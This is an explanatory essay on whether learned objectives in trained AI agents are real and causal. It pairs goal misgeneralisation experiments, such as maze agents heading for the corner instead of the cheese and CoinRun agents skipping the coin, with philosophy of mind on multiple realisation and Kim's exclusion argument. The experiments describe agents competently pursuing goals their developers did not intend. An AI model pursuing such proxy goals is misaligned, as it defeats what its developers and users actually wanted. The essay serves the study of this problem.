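# Whether learned objectives in AI systems are real, causally efficacious properties

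## What a learned objective is, and what it would be for one to be real

A learned objective is the goal, if there is one, that an AI system pursues as a result of its training. It can differ from the score that the training raises. This difference matters to AI safety researchers because a system can pass every test its developers give it and then, in new circumstances, work competently towards something nobody asked for. Philosophers have long argued over whether beliefs and desires are real states that move a body, or only a useful way of talking about nerve cells. The same dispute arises for trained networks, which have a practical advantage for experimenters, who can read every number in a network and rerun it as often as they like.

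### How training sets the parameters

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a picture, into an output, such as a choice of move, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the network runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input.

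Before training, the parameters are random and the outputs useless. Training repeats a short cycle. The network runs on some inputs, a formula scores the results, and the training program works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the score. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward. The system acts in an environment and receives reward for certain outcomes, and the updates raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

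No programmer writes a goal into the parameters at any stage. The score is external to the network and affects it only during training. If the finished network has a goal, that is because parameters that produce goal-like behaviour happened to score well.

### Four things that go by the name of "the objective"

People use "the objective" of a trained system for at least four things:

- the training score, which is the loss or reward formula that drives the updates;
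- the developers' intention, which is what they hoped to get by using that formula;
- the behavioural objective, which is the goal that best describes what the trained system does, including in situations it never met in training;
- the represented objective, which is some state inside the system that stands for a goal and steers its choices towards it.

Anyone with access to the code can read the training score. The intention is in people's heads and is often vaguer than the code. "Learned objective" could mean either the behavioural or the represented objective, and much of the dispute is about whether a system that has one must also have the other.

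### The maze agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished some of these using a small game in which a mouse must find cheese in a maze. The original game places the cheese at random, but the team changed the maze generator so that it was always in the upper right corner. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilt the game as "Cheese in the Corner", traces the idea of a navigation task with a misleading location to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.) By the paper's standard settings, the agent, which saw only pixels, trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. With that many layouts, it could not rely on a memorised route and had to learn to navigate mazes.

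Then the researchers put the cheese in random places. The agent still navigated the corridors competently, but it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. The same thing happened when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, a term they took from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022): outside its training conditions a system keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. A system that simply blundered about in the new mazes would show a failure of capability instead. The paper also has a formal version of the distinction. Take a record τ of the agent's moves in the new environment and compare two explanations of it. On one, an agent with some goal produced the record, and its probability is an average over candidate reward functions R, each weighted by its prior plausibility η:

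$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The rival explanation is that a device, a fixed rule of response with no goal, produced the record, and the average is taken over such rules. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred when reward is low and the record is more probable on the agent explanation. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20×20 grid. The probability that an agent had produced the paths was 0.9999 for those that led reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for those that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route. However, the researchers generated these paths from rules they wrote to imitate each kind of failure, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in richer environments. The conclusion that the maze agent itself was pursuing something rests on watching it.

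They also call the reward the "intended objective", which conflates the training score with what the developers intended. This does little harm in the maze, since the designers wanted the mouse to get the cheese and rewarded it for doing so.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere inside a region around the corner, and found that the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. In new mazes this network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, it went to the cheese in 71.4 per cent of cases. A statistical model using three distances (corner to cheese, and two measures of how far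 the cheese lay from the point of decision) predicted its choice correctly in 82.4 per cent. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. A single goal that trades nearness of cheese against nearness of corner seems to fit those figures about as well, and the model still gets nearly a fifth of the choices wrong. "The maze agent seeks the corner" is a fair summary of the agent whose cheese never moved in training, but it is at best partly true of the 5×5 agent.

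### Why the training data left the goal open

The agent was trained only in mazes where the cheese was in the corner. In those mazes, "it seeks the cheese" and "it seeks the corner" predict the same route and the same reward, so parameters that produced cheese-seeking would have received the same score as parameters that produced corner-seeking. Only a maze with the cheese elsewhere could distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inferring a person's or machine's goals from its behavior: two goals can both make the observed behavior optimal but require different behavior in situations nobody has observed.

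So something other than the data determined which solution training produced. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. A fixed corner is presumably easier to learn than a small yellow object that could be anywhere, but the maze result alone doesn't establish that this is why the agent went to the corner.

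Newer work suggests that the bias is at least orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The reward placed no constraint on most of these choices, so the agents could have chosen erratically. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B rises smoothly with the gap between their scores. After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they could predict the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the rest, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They also found that a preference from the first stage of training tends to persist through the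 second, and that swapping the order of the stages can change the final preferences considerably. Even when an agent scores well on its most recent training task, that score is therefore a poor guide to which objects it will pursue.

### Levels of description

All of this describes the agent as going for things. One can also describe it in terms that mention no goal:

- Electronics: voltages switching in the transistors of a chip.
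- Arithmetic: the multiplications and additions that those voltages carry out.
- Network: the same arithmetic, organised into 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (layers that pass small filters across a picture) in the agent that Mini and colleagues studied.
- Representations: what the activations carry information about. About halfway through that network there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids, and Mini and colleagues identified eleven grids that track the position of the cheese.
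- Goals: the agent is heading for the corner, or for the cheese.

Nobody disputes the voltages or the arithmetic. Saying that the system represents something takes more interpretation, though Mini and colleagues supported their claim that an agent represents the cheese's location by editing the relevant activations, which partly redirected the agent. Even so, representing where the cheese is does not amount to having a goal of reaching it, since an agent could track the cheese in order to avoid it.

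Three terms serve for relating the top of this list to the bottom.

Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when things cannot differ in the higher-level properties without also differing in the lower-level ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger's copy of an El Greco, which matches the original in every molecule and so must also match it in its arrangement of colours and shapes.

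On the leading account in the philosophy of mind, a lower-level state realises a higher-level property when it plays the causal role that goes with that property, which means having the right kinds of causes and effects. Philosophers still dispute which account is correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes.

An intervention changes one variable from outside, so that an observer can attribute what follows to that variable. It doesn't have to be a human act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues against theories that make free action central to causation.

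The forger's copy matches the original's colours, but El Greco did not paint it, because authorship depends on a painting's history, which its molecules do not determine. A training score also depends on history. Someone could in principle type the maze agent's 3.5 million parameters into a blank network by hand, and the copy would move through mazes exactly as the original does without ever having earned a reward. If the agent's goal supervenes on its parameters, the copy has the goal too. But supervenience means only that two sets of properties vary together. It leaves open why they do, and whether the higher-level set has any effects.

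### Three questions in one

To call a learned objective real is to make several claims at once, and someone could accept one of them and reject another.

One question is whether a learned objective exists independently of an observer's interests. Some of the vocabulary, such as "misgeneralised", does depend on those interests. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up to this experiment, points out that the agent has misgeneralised if its designer intended the goal to be a line. A designer who wanted yellow things would call the same behaviour a success. The agent's tendency is the same in both cases, and a realist about learned objectives will say that the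 tendency is what matters. An opponent can answer that "goes for yellow things" is one of many descriptions that fit those trials, and that people choose it because it is useful to them.

One question is whether a learned objective causes behaviour, since a trained system can contain a quantity that researchers can read but that has no effect on what the system does. Langosco and colleagues found a case in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past enemies to a coin at the right-hand end of the level. Their agent had two outputs, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward, which training used to improve the actor. The critic's estimate peaked just short of the end wall, whether or not a coin was in view. This looks as much like a represented objective as anything does. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor carried on through it all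 114 times it reached it, so the high estimate at the wall was not holding it back. A more general doubt applies even to a state that does seem to affect behaviour. The system's arithmetic already determines every move, so it is not obvious what is left for a goal to explain or cause.

Changing what an agent does may not require a view on the other questions about its objective. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Neither remedy depended on knowing whether the network contained a goal. Langosco and colleagues expressly do not claim that their agents contain an internal optimiser, a part that searches for options that score well on a stored objective.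 Discovering an objective is harder than changing behaviour. A network might have a definite objective that no practical set of tests would reveal, because for any finite set of mazes, some pair of goals predicts the same moves in all of them.

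## How a goal can be realised by physics without being reducible to it

If a network can have a definite objective that no practical set of tests would reveal, the objective is a fact about the network that goes beyond its observed behaviour. A physicalist will add that this fact depends entirely on the machine's physical state. That leaves open whether "having the goal of reaching the corner" is just another name for some physical property, as "temperature" turned out to be another name for the average kinetic energy of molecules.

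Non-reductive physicalists say it is not. Applied to the maze agent, their view comes to three claims:

1. Goals supervene on physical properties, so two agents cannot differ in their goals without differing physically.
2. Having a goal is not identical to having any physical property, such as a pattern of voltages.
3. Having a goal has effects. The agent turns right at a junction partly because it is heading for the corner.

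Kim, one of this view's chief opponents, called it the new orthodoxy on the mind-body problem in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). The claim about effects matters most to a realist. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler traces the principle that everything real can have a causal influence back to Plato, and by that standard a goal with no effects would not be real. The exclusion argument, covered next, is meant to show that anyone who accepts the first two claims must give up the third.

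### Particular events and types of event

"The goal is physical" can mean two things. Suppose the agent turns towards the corner at its fortieth step in a maze. One claim is that this episode of corner-seeking is the same event as a particular burst of switching in a chip. A much stronger claim is that corner-seeking in general is one physical type, so that the same kind of physical event occurs wherever any agent seeks a corner. Philosophers call particular events tokens, and Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, distinguish token identity from type identity in this way.

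Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, pointed out that token identity does not entail type identity. Two events can both be entirely physical and belong to the same psychological type without sharing any interesting physical property. Non-reductive physicalists can therefore accept, and many do, that every episode of goal-pursuit is a physical event.

Donald Davidson had reached a similar position in 1970 without appealing to variety among brains. He assumed that mental events cause physical ones, that a strict law covers every pair of cause and effect, and that no strict law uses mental terms. A decision that causes an arm to move must then fall under a strict law through a physical description. So the decision is a physical event, although no strict law links the type "decision" to a physical type. Davidson denied that strict laws could use mental terms because, he argued, we ascribe beliefs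 and desires by asking what would make a person rational overall. It isn't clear that this argument applies to a maze agent.

### The argument from multiple realisability

The better-known case against type identity comes from Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, an essay he first published in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as two premises and a conclusion, which come to roughly this:

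1. Distinct kinds of physical state can realise the same mental property.
2. A property that distinct physical kinds can realise is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental properties are not identical to any one physical kind.

Putnam offered the opening premise as an empirical hypothesis. Anyone who identifies mental states with brain states has to find, for each mental state, a single physical-chemical state shared by every creature in that mental state. One exception would refute the theory, and Putnam thought that hunger in mammals and octopuses was probably an exception. He admitted that he could be wrong, because the eyes of the two animals evolved separately from different kinds of cells and ended up with virtually identical structures, and their brains might have converged as well.

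Putnam proposed that a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal share a functional state. Such states can be defined by a table that lists, for each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of each motor output. Anything that fits the table has the states, regardless of what it is made of. Putnam thought the table for a creature that can feel pain would have to include something like a preference function, a ranking of outcomes as better or worse, which is close to what people mean by a goal. He also observed that a body joined to an immaterial soul could fit such a table, so functional organisation alone doesn't establish physicalism, and supervenience has to be a separate claim.

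The other premise can be avoided, although it looks like plain logic. If hunger were identical to both the mammal's state and the octopus's, those two states would be identical to each other. But hunger could instead be the state of being in *either* the mammal's condition *or* the octopus's. Putnam dismissed this option as ad hoc without giving a reason, and Fodor supplied one.

Fodor began from what a reduction would need. Let a law of psychology or economics link a property S₁ to a property S₂. Reducing it to physics takes a physical law linking P to Q, and two "bridge laws" to connect the vocabularies:

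$$S_1x\rightarrow S_2x \qquad S_1x\leftrightarrow Px \qquad S_2x\leftrightarrow Qx \qquad Px\rightarrow Qx$$

His example was Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. Some payments are made of wampum, some of dollar bills and some of a signature on a cheque. Each payment is a physical event, but the physical predicate that covers all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long string of unlike conditions joined by "or":

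$$S_1x\leftrightarrow P_1x\lor P_2x\lor\dots\lor P_nx$$

Fodor was willing to accept that some statement of this form is true, but he denied that it is a law, because joining laws with "or" does not generally produce another law. Sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrate, and friction causes heat, but "sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrate or heat" is not a further law. He allowed that one could count such statements as laws, but one would then need a new account of what makes a property a scientific kind.

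This picture is attractive partly because it explains why rules about goals have exceptions. The rule "an agent that seeks the corner gets there" sometimes fails. On Fodor's account, it fails when one of the many physical states that realise corner-seeking has an unusual physical effect. The physical laws have no exceptions, and the rule about goals still holds in most cases. A rule without exceptions would need a separate clause for every kind of physical state that realises corner-seeking, and would no longer be a rule about corner-seekers.

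Fodor also argued that if machines such as computers could satisfy psychological descriptions without satisfying any neurological ones, no law could equate psychological kinds with neurological kinds.

### How reductionists reply

Kim accepted that different creatures realise pain differently and concluded that one should reduce it in each kind of creature separately. For systems of a given physical structure T, he held, some physical property goes with the mental property M as a matter of law:

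$$Tx\rightarrow(Mx\leftrightarrow P_Tx)$$

He supported this by imagining an engineer who builds a system with a certain psychology. To control when each mental state does and does not occur, the engineer needs a physical state that is both necessary and sufficient for it in that system. David Lewis held a related view. According to Closer to Truth's *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory*, the causal role settles what counts as pain, while the pain itself is whatever physical state occupies that role in a given population. Endicott's *Species-Specific Properties* describes the resulting position as one on which human pain is not multiply realised, even though pain in general may be.

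Human pain and octopus pain then become two properties, which makes it hard to say why both are pain. Pober (2022) calls this the generality problem. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, likewise find that the local reductions of Kim and Lewis do not together reduce a whole theory. It is also unclear where the narrowing stops. Kim concedes that the physical basis of pain might change over time within one organism, and that a system with backup mechanisms would need an "or" in its own local law. Two neural network training runs that differ only in their random starting points can produce different parameters, so T might cover only a single trained network. We would learn very little about goals in general from such a local identity, though it might be all that someone inspecting that network needs.

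Kim also turned the argument against its users. He argued that if the realisers of a psychological kind have nothing in common, we have no reason to expect what is true of some to be true of the rest. *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock's (1993) reply to Kim, quotes him as concluding that such kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". But Fodor had never claimed that realisers share nothing. They share the effects by which they are classified together, and he expected a lower-level science to explain why physically different states have the same effects. In trained networks, part of the explanation is that training adjusts whatever parameters it starts from until the behaviour scores well.

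Another objection is that the supposed examples of multiple realisation are not genuine. Kistler notes that neuroscientists study vision in cats and macaques, and learning in a sea slug, on the assumption that many of the mechanisms are shared across species, and that their success supports this assumption. Where the mechanism is the same, there is only one realiser, and nothing prevents a reduction. The opposite objection is that the mental property differs. Perhaps "hunger" covers one state in an octopus and another in a mammal, and we use a single word because we have not looked closely. *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration* (Rupert, 2022) asks what makes two states that look distinct belong to the same higher-level type. An advocate of multiple realisability needs to answer that question for each example.

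Both complaints rely on describing minds coarsely and brains finely, which makes one mental state appear to have many realisers. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists don't describe brains so finely, because they use function as well as anatomy to mark out brain areas, and that different species share brain states when counted this way. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, answer that this may work for comparisons among animals but not for those that include artificial networks. A network on a chip could share a "brain state" with a person only if brain states were defined by function alone, and a state defined that way is what Putnam meant by a functional state.

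### Forty-eight copies of one network

A small network shows how much multiple realisation comes for free. Take one input *x*, one output, and three hidden units, which are the intermediate numbers computed on the way from one to the other:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{3}v_i\tanh(w_ix+b_i)$$

Unit *i* multiplies the input by *wᵢ*, adds *bᵢ*, and applies tanh to the result. Tanh is an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. The number *vᵢ* sets how much the unit adds to the output.

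Swapping two units, along with all their parameters, only changes the order of the sum. Three units have 3! = 6 orders, so six settings of the parameters compute the same function. Reversing the signs of a unit's three parameters also leaves its contribution unchanged, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), so 3 tanh(2*x* + 1) equals −3 tanh(−2*x* − 1) for every *x*. Each unit allows two choices of sign, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations of signs and 6 × 8 = 48 settings altogether. (There are fewer if a unit's parameters are all zero, or if two units match apart from sign.) With a hundred hidden units, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸⁸.

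So the function is multiply realised if its realisers are exact parameter settings. This shouldn't worry a reductionist much, because the 48 settings, unlike wampum and cheques, share an obvious description as these three units in any order and with either sign. Such mild multiple realisation is common. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, note that even dropping decimal places yields a coarser description that supervenes on the finer one. Vast numbers of exact settings realise the same network parameters rounded to two places, but rounding doesn't create a new kind of property.

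The example shows even less about goals. If one of the 48 networks had a goal, presumably all of them would, but a critic could reply that the goal is just the function they share. Showing that a *goal* is multiply realised requires systems that pursue the same thing but compute different functions or have different architectures.

The maze experiments give preliminary evidence that different systems can share a goal. Langosco and colleagues' training produced corner-seeking agents from several random starting points, and those agents probably don't compute exactly the same function. One could add a hand-written program that finds the corner by searching a map. But these systems might behave alike without sharing a goal. Suppose one agent moves up or right whenever it can, while another plans a path to the corner. They behave the same way in most mazes, but if the only route starts by going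 left and down, the planning agent gets through and the other may not. That would be a reason to say that they never had the same goal. A convincing case for a shared goal would need the systems to behave alike in mazes like that one, and evidence that they differ internally.

How hard it is to show that a goal is multiply realised depends on what a goal is. If the right behaviour is enough for having a goal, then goals are multiply realised almost automatically. If a goal requires an internal state that represents it, then we must find such a state in each system and show that it has the same function.

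### Why the internals still matter

McGrath and Russin argue that even if a goal could be realised in many ways, the details of a particular realiser can still be relevant to studying it. They think the opposite inference confuses two kinds of autonomy. Ontological autonomy means that mental kinds are not kinds at the level of the realisers. They think multiple realisability supports this, provided that a wildly disjunctive physical kind cannot be a mental kind. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and must study the mind without studying what realises it, which they argue does not follow from multiple realisability.

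They use chess as an illustration. People play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so a piece's shape cannot be what makes it a pawn. But someone who had to work out the rules by watching could learn a good deal from shape. The pieces in the front row all look alike, which strongly suggests that they all move alike. With coconuts this hint might be missing, but it is still useful where it exists.

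People have made the same mistaken inference in both directions. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were at best implementations of the symbolic processes psychologists already studied, and McGrath and Russin think they relied on the inference to set the networks aside. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned in reverse, arguing that mental states must not be multiply realised because neuroscience has plainly helped psychology. If the inference is bad, both arguments fail. McGrath and Russin say they have not shown that psychologists *must* look at the lower level, since there might be other reasons for working from the top down.

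The chess analogy makes network research look easier than it is in one respect. Chess sets have matching pawns because their makers want players to recognise them, but no one designs a trained network's activations to be recognised. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network's internals offer comparable hints. Some evidently do in the agent that Mini and colleagues studied, since the team could pick out the grids of activations that track the cheese.

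However, the positions of those grids mean nothing outside that network. Someone could shuffle the grids and adjust the connections to match, and the agent would behave identically. Such shuffling also makes it harder to read a network's task from its raw parameters, which researchers have tried and failed to do. Other networks might still share a role that we can describe, that of a state that changes when the cheese moves and redirects the agent when someone edits it. A second network may realise the same goal differently, so failing to find the first network's pattern in it does not show that it lacks the goal.

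None of this requires a researcher to take sides on reduction. Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that explaining a mind by its mechanisms always relies on identities between types, and so is fundamentally reductive. If so, Kim's local identities seem enough to explain a single network. Fodor thought the main point of reduction was to explain the physical mechanisms by which things come to obey higher-level laws, and that one could do this without finding a physical kind to match each higher-level kind. The dispute matters more when researchers generalise. To claim that a certain kind of training tends to produce corner-seekers, they need a test for corner-seeking that applies to networks with different internals, and a local identity found in one network does not provide that test.

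## The argument that lower-level causes leave a goal nothing to do

Suppose the agent that Mini and colleagues studied turns left at a junction, towards the cheese. Its parameters and input image already determine the turn, through arithmetic that can be described without reference to cheese, yet it is natural to say that the agent turned left because it was seeking the cheese. Norman Malcolm raised a parallel worry about human action in 1968, and Kim developed it over the following decades into the best-known argument against non-reductive physicalism.

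### The steps of the argument

Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, presents the core of the argument as a clash between claims that each look plausible. With supervenience added, and with G standing for the property of seeking the cheese, Kim's premises are:

1. Distinctness: G is not identical to any physical property.
2. Supervenience: whenever G is present, some physical property is present that guarantees G.
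3. Causal closure: a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. No systematic overdetermination: the effects of goals do not routinely have two independent sufficient causes, as a death does when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once.
5. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

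Now suppose that G causes the left turn. The turn is a physical event in a machine, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, P, at the same moment. By distinctness, G is not P, so the turn has two causes. By exclusion, it can't have both unless it is overdetermined, and by premise 4 it isn't. Denying that P is a cause would violate closure, so G does not cause the turn.

The argument needs the supervenience premise only to answer the claim that goals cause other goals, even if they don't cause moves. For example, seeking the cheese might cause the agent to adopt the subgoal of reaching the next junction. But the subgoal has its own physical base, which guarantees the subgoal no matter what happened earlier, so it seems that G can cause the subgoal only by causing that base. Because the base is physical, the reasoning about the turn applies to it too.

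Some philosophers use "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have *only* physical causes, which by itself would rule out a distinct goal as a cause. The exclusion premise, as worded, still allows G to be a partial cause alongside P. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Kim ruled this out with a stricter version, on which an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause, partial or sufficient.

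Kim thought it obvious that beliefs and desires cause actions, so he gave up the premise that mental properties are distinct from physical ones. Denying that human mental states have effects is hard to accept, since people who could not act on their reasons would hardly be responsible for anything. Nobody holds a maze agent responsible, so one could more easily accept that its goal has no effects. An argument from evolution applies better to AI systems. Organisms tend to inherit traits that help them survive, so mental states probably have effects. Similarly, training responds only to how a network behaves, so a goal with no effect on behaviour could not raise the score. This is only suggestive, because both natural selection and training can preserve useless by-products.

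### The same argument about a network

Write *a*₀ for the picture, *aₖ* for the activations at layer *k*, and *θₖ* for the parameters used there. Each layer computes

$$a_{k+1}=f_k(a_k,\theta_k)$$

and in agents of this type the last layer gives a probability for each move, from which a random draw picks one. The picture, the parameters and the draw together determine the move. (If one prefers to leave the draw out, the arithmetic still fixes the probabilities, and Bennett notes that weakening closure in this way changes little.) No term in the equation stands for wanting cheese, so it is hard to see what wanting cheese could add.

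In one respect the argument is stronger for AI systems than for people. The evidence for closure in brains is indirect and consists mainly of conservation laws and neuroscientists' success in tracing behaviour to neural causes. With a network, anyone who has the parameters can redo the multiplications and get the same moves.

However, a network's arithmetic is distinct from the physics of the chip that runs it. An activation of 0.7 is what a group of voltages stands for under the chip's coding scheme, and a different chip can encode the same activation differently. The arithmetic also isn't causally closed. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory, the next activation changes in a way the equation doesn't account for. The equation holds only as long as the hardware works properly, so it is a rule with exceptions, much like the rules about goals that Fodor discussed.

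Someone who says that the agent "is only doing arithmetic" therefore already accepts that a higher-level property has effects. If multiplications can cause the agent to turn even though the voltages are sufficient to make it turn, we need some further reason to deny that a goal can cause it to turn.

### Whether a goal and its realiser compete

Closure is difficult to deny for a chip. Emergentists, who hold that organised wholes have causal powers their parts lack, might object that organisation matters. It does, since an agent with its parameters shuffled at random would be useless in a maze, but the equation already specifies which parameter multiplies which activation, so the organisation is part of P. Kim described the idea that some physical effects lack sufficient physical causes as a "relapse into Cartesian interactionist dualism", the view that a non-physical mind moves the body.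 Giving up supervenience is no easier for a physicalist, since two machines could then match in every physical respect and still differ in their goals.

The remaining principle is exclusion, which depends on what counts as overdetermination. Kim once called it "virtually an analytic truth", meaning that it is virtually true by the meanings of its words. Morris (2023) disagrees in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, citing a counterexample from Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane. When a hammer lies on soft clay and its head makes a dent, both the head and the hammer cause the dent. The two are distinct, but they don't overdetermine the dent in the way that separate shots from a firing squad overdetermine a death.

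Kim also supported the principle by arguing that if every action had two sufficient causes, every action would involve a massive coincidence. This is a good objection to two unrelated causes that always happen to occur together. But a goal and its realiser are related, and if the realiser guarantees the goal, it is no coincidence that they occur together.

Bennett tries to say exactly what distinguishes a goal from a second rifleman. For two causes *m* and *p* to overdetermine an effect *e*, she argues, both of these must be true:

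- if *m* had happened without *p*, *e* would still have happened;
- if *p* had happened without *m*, *e* would still have happened.

They must also be non-vacuously true, which requires that their "if" clauses describe something possible. Two riflemen pass this test. If *m* is seeking the cheese and *p* is its physical basis, the result depends on how much *p* includes. If *p* includes everything in the machine that bears on the goal, it cannot occur without *m*, and the statement about *p* without *m* is vacuous. If *p* is only the hardware state behind the eleven grids of activations that track the cheese, it could occur without the goal, for instance in a network whose later layers ignored those grids. But in such a network *p* would not turn the agent left, so the statement is false. Bennett's own example is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers conventionally use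 as the physical basis of pain. C-fibres could fire in a dish without any pain, but then they would not pull a hand away from a stove.

On either reading, the goal and its realiser fail a necessary condition for overdetermination. A much better candidate would be a network with two separate circuits, each of which would turn the agent left if someone deleted the other. Bennett regards the choice between saying that a goal and its realiser do not overdetermine the turn and saying that they do so harmlessly as a matter of terminology.

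Bennett concludes that only physicalists, who hold that the physical facts necessitate the goal, can escape the argument with this reply. Suppose someone thinks instead that only an extra law of nature connects goals to hardware, and that this law could fail. For that person, the nearest case of *p* without *m* is one in which the law fails and everything physical stays the same. By closure, the agent still turns left, so the statement about *p* without *m* is true.

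Kim knew that a goal and its realiser are not independent, and wrote that the problem "arises because the two potential causes are not independent events". Morris finds it odd that both sides start from this fact and draw opposite conclusions, and suggests that the complaint is really about economy. Each shot from a firing squad has some effects of its own, such as a separate bang, but a goal distinct from its realiser never has an effect that lacks a sufficient physical cause. Believing in such a cause therefore looks like a breach of Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than one needs.

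Morris claims only that the debate should be about how much this kind of economy matters, and it may not matter much. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that we should be sparing with fundamental things but need not be sparing with whatever follows from them. On that view, a goal that follows from the hardware does not make a theory less economical. This answers the charge that non-reductive physicalists believe in too many things. It does less to answer the charge that goals are idle, since something could follow from fundamental things and still do nothing. Bennett claims to have removed one objection to mental causation without having shown how mental states cause anything, and she accepts that physicalists cannot give mental states causal powers independent of the physical.

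### Programming for an effect

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted that lower-level properties produce the effect, but gave higher-level properties a different role. In their terms, a property "programs for" an effect when its presence ensures that some lower-level property is present which produces that effect. In a well-known example, a sealed flask cracks when the water in it boils. One particular group of molecules breaks the glass, but the temperature made it all but certain that some group would. In the same way, particular activations turned the agent left, but its seeking the cheese made it likely that whatever activations occurred would turn it left. This explanation tells us that the agent would also have turned left in many slightly different mazes, which a calculation for one picture does not show.

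Kim thought that this account leaves higher-level properties epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, argues that people on both sides have conflated program explanation with Kim's model of supervenient causation. *Playing Pong with the Mind?* gives some support to Kim's suspicion. It applies the program model to the early computer game Pong and finds that the model counts some intuitively epiphenomenal relations as causal. In such a game, the ball on the screen turns back when it meets the paddle, but the image of the paddle doesn't stop it, because the game's code moves both images. Someone could still predict the ball's path very well from the paddle's position, and a goal might similarly help an observer predict a system's behavior without causing it.

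The program model is harder to fault as an account of explanation. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, states the whole exclusion problem in terms of complete causal explanations, so the question is whether a complete physical explanation of the turn rules out one that cites the goal. Kim's own principle about explanation ruled out a second complete explanation only if it was independent of the first, and an explanation that cites the goal is not independent, because the goal depends on the hardware. Kim could therefore accept "it turned left because it was seeking the cheese" as an explanation while denying that the goal produced the turn.

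### Sharing the realiser's powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson argue that higher-level properties are causes as well as parts of explanations. On their view, a higher-level property has some, but not all, of the causal powers of its realiser. Pain can make someone wince or groan. The nerve firing that realises it can do that too, but it can also tip a very sensitive scale. Similarly, the hardware state that realises cheese-seeking can both turn the agent and warm the chip, but only the power to turn the agent belongs to the goal. The goal and the hardware state do not compete to cause the turn, because the goal's powers are included in the hardware state's powers. Shoemaker compares this to a man killed by the one shot in a volley that hits him, where both the shot and the volley kill him.

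Critics have asked whether this counts the same power twice, once for the goal and once for the hardware. Identifying the particular goal state with the particular hardware state avoids the double counting, but it concedes much of what Kim wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the complaint that if the goal is part of its physical cause, the physical cause depends on the goal, since wholes depend on their parts. Physicalists think the goal depends on the physical cause.

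The subset view also fits Kim's Causal Inheritance Principle, which exposes it to an objection. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* describes the principle as the requirement that a higher-level property inherit its causal powers from those of its realiser. If every power of the goal is also a power of the hardware, Kim can ask why we need the goal as a further property. A defender can answer that the goal picks out the powers that matter to the turn and leaves out those that don't, such as the power to warm the chip. That is a good reason to call the goal causally relevant, but the goal still gives the machine no ability that its hardware lacked.

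### Kim's way out

Kim solves the problem by denying that G and P are distinct. He uses the local identities he proposed for each kind of creature, so that seeking the cheese, in this agent, is whatever physical property plays that role. G is then P, so the turn has no second cause to exclude. The goal keeps its effects but is reducible to P.

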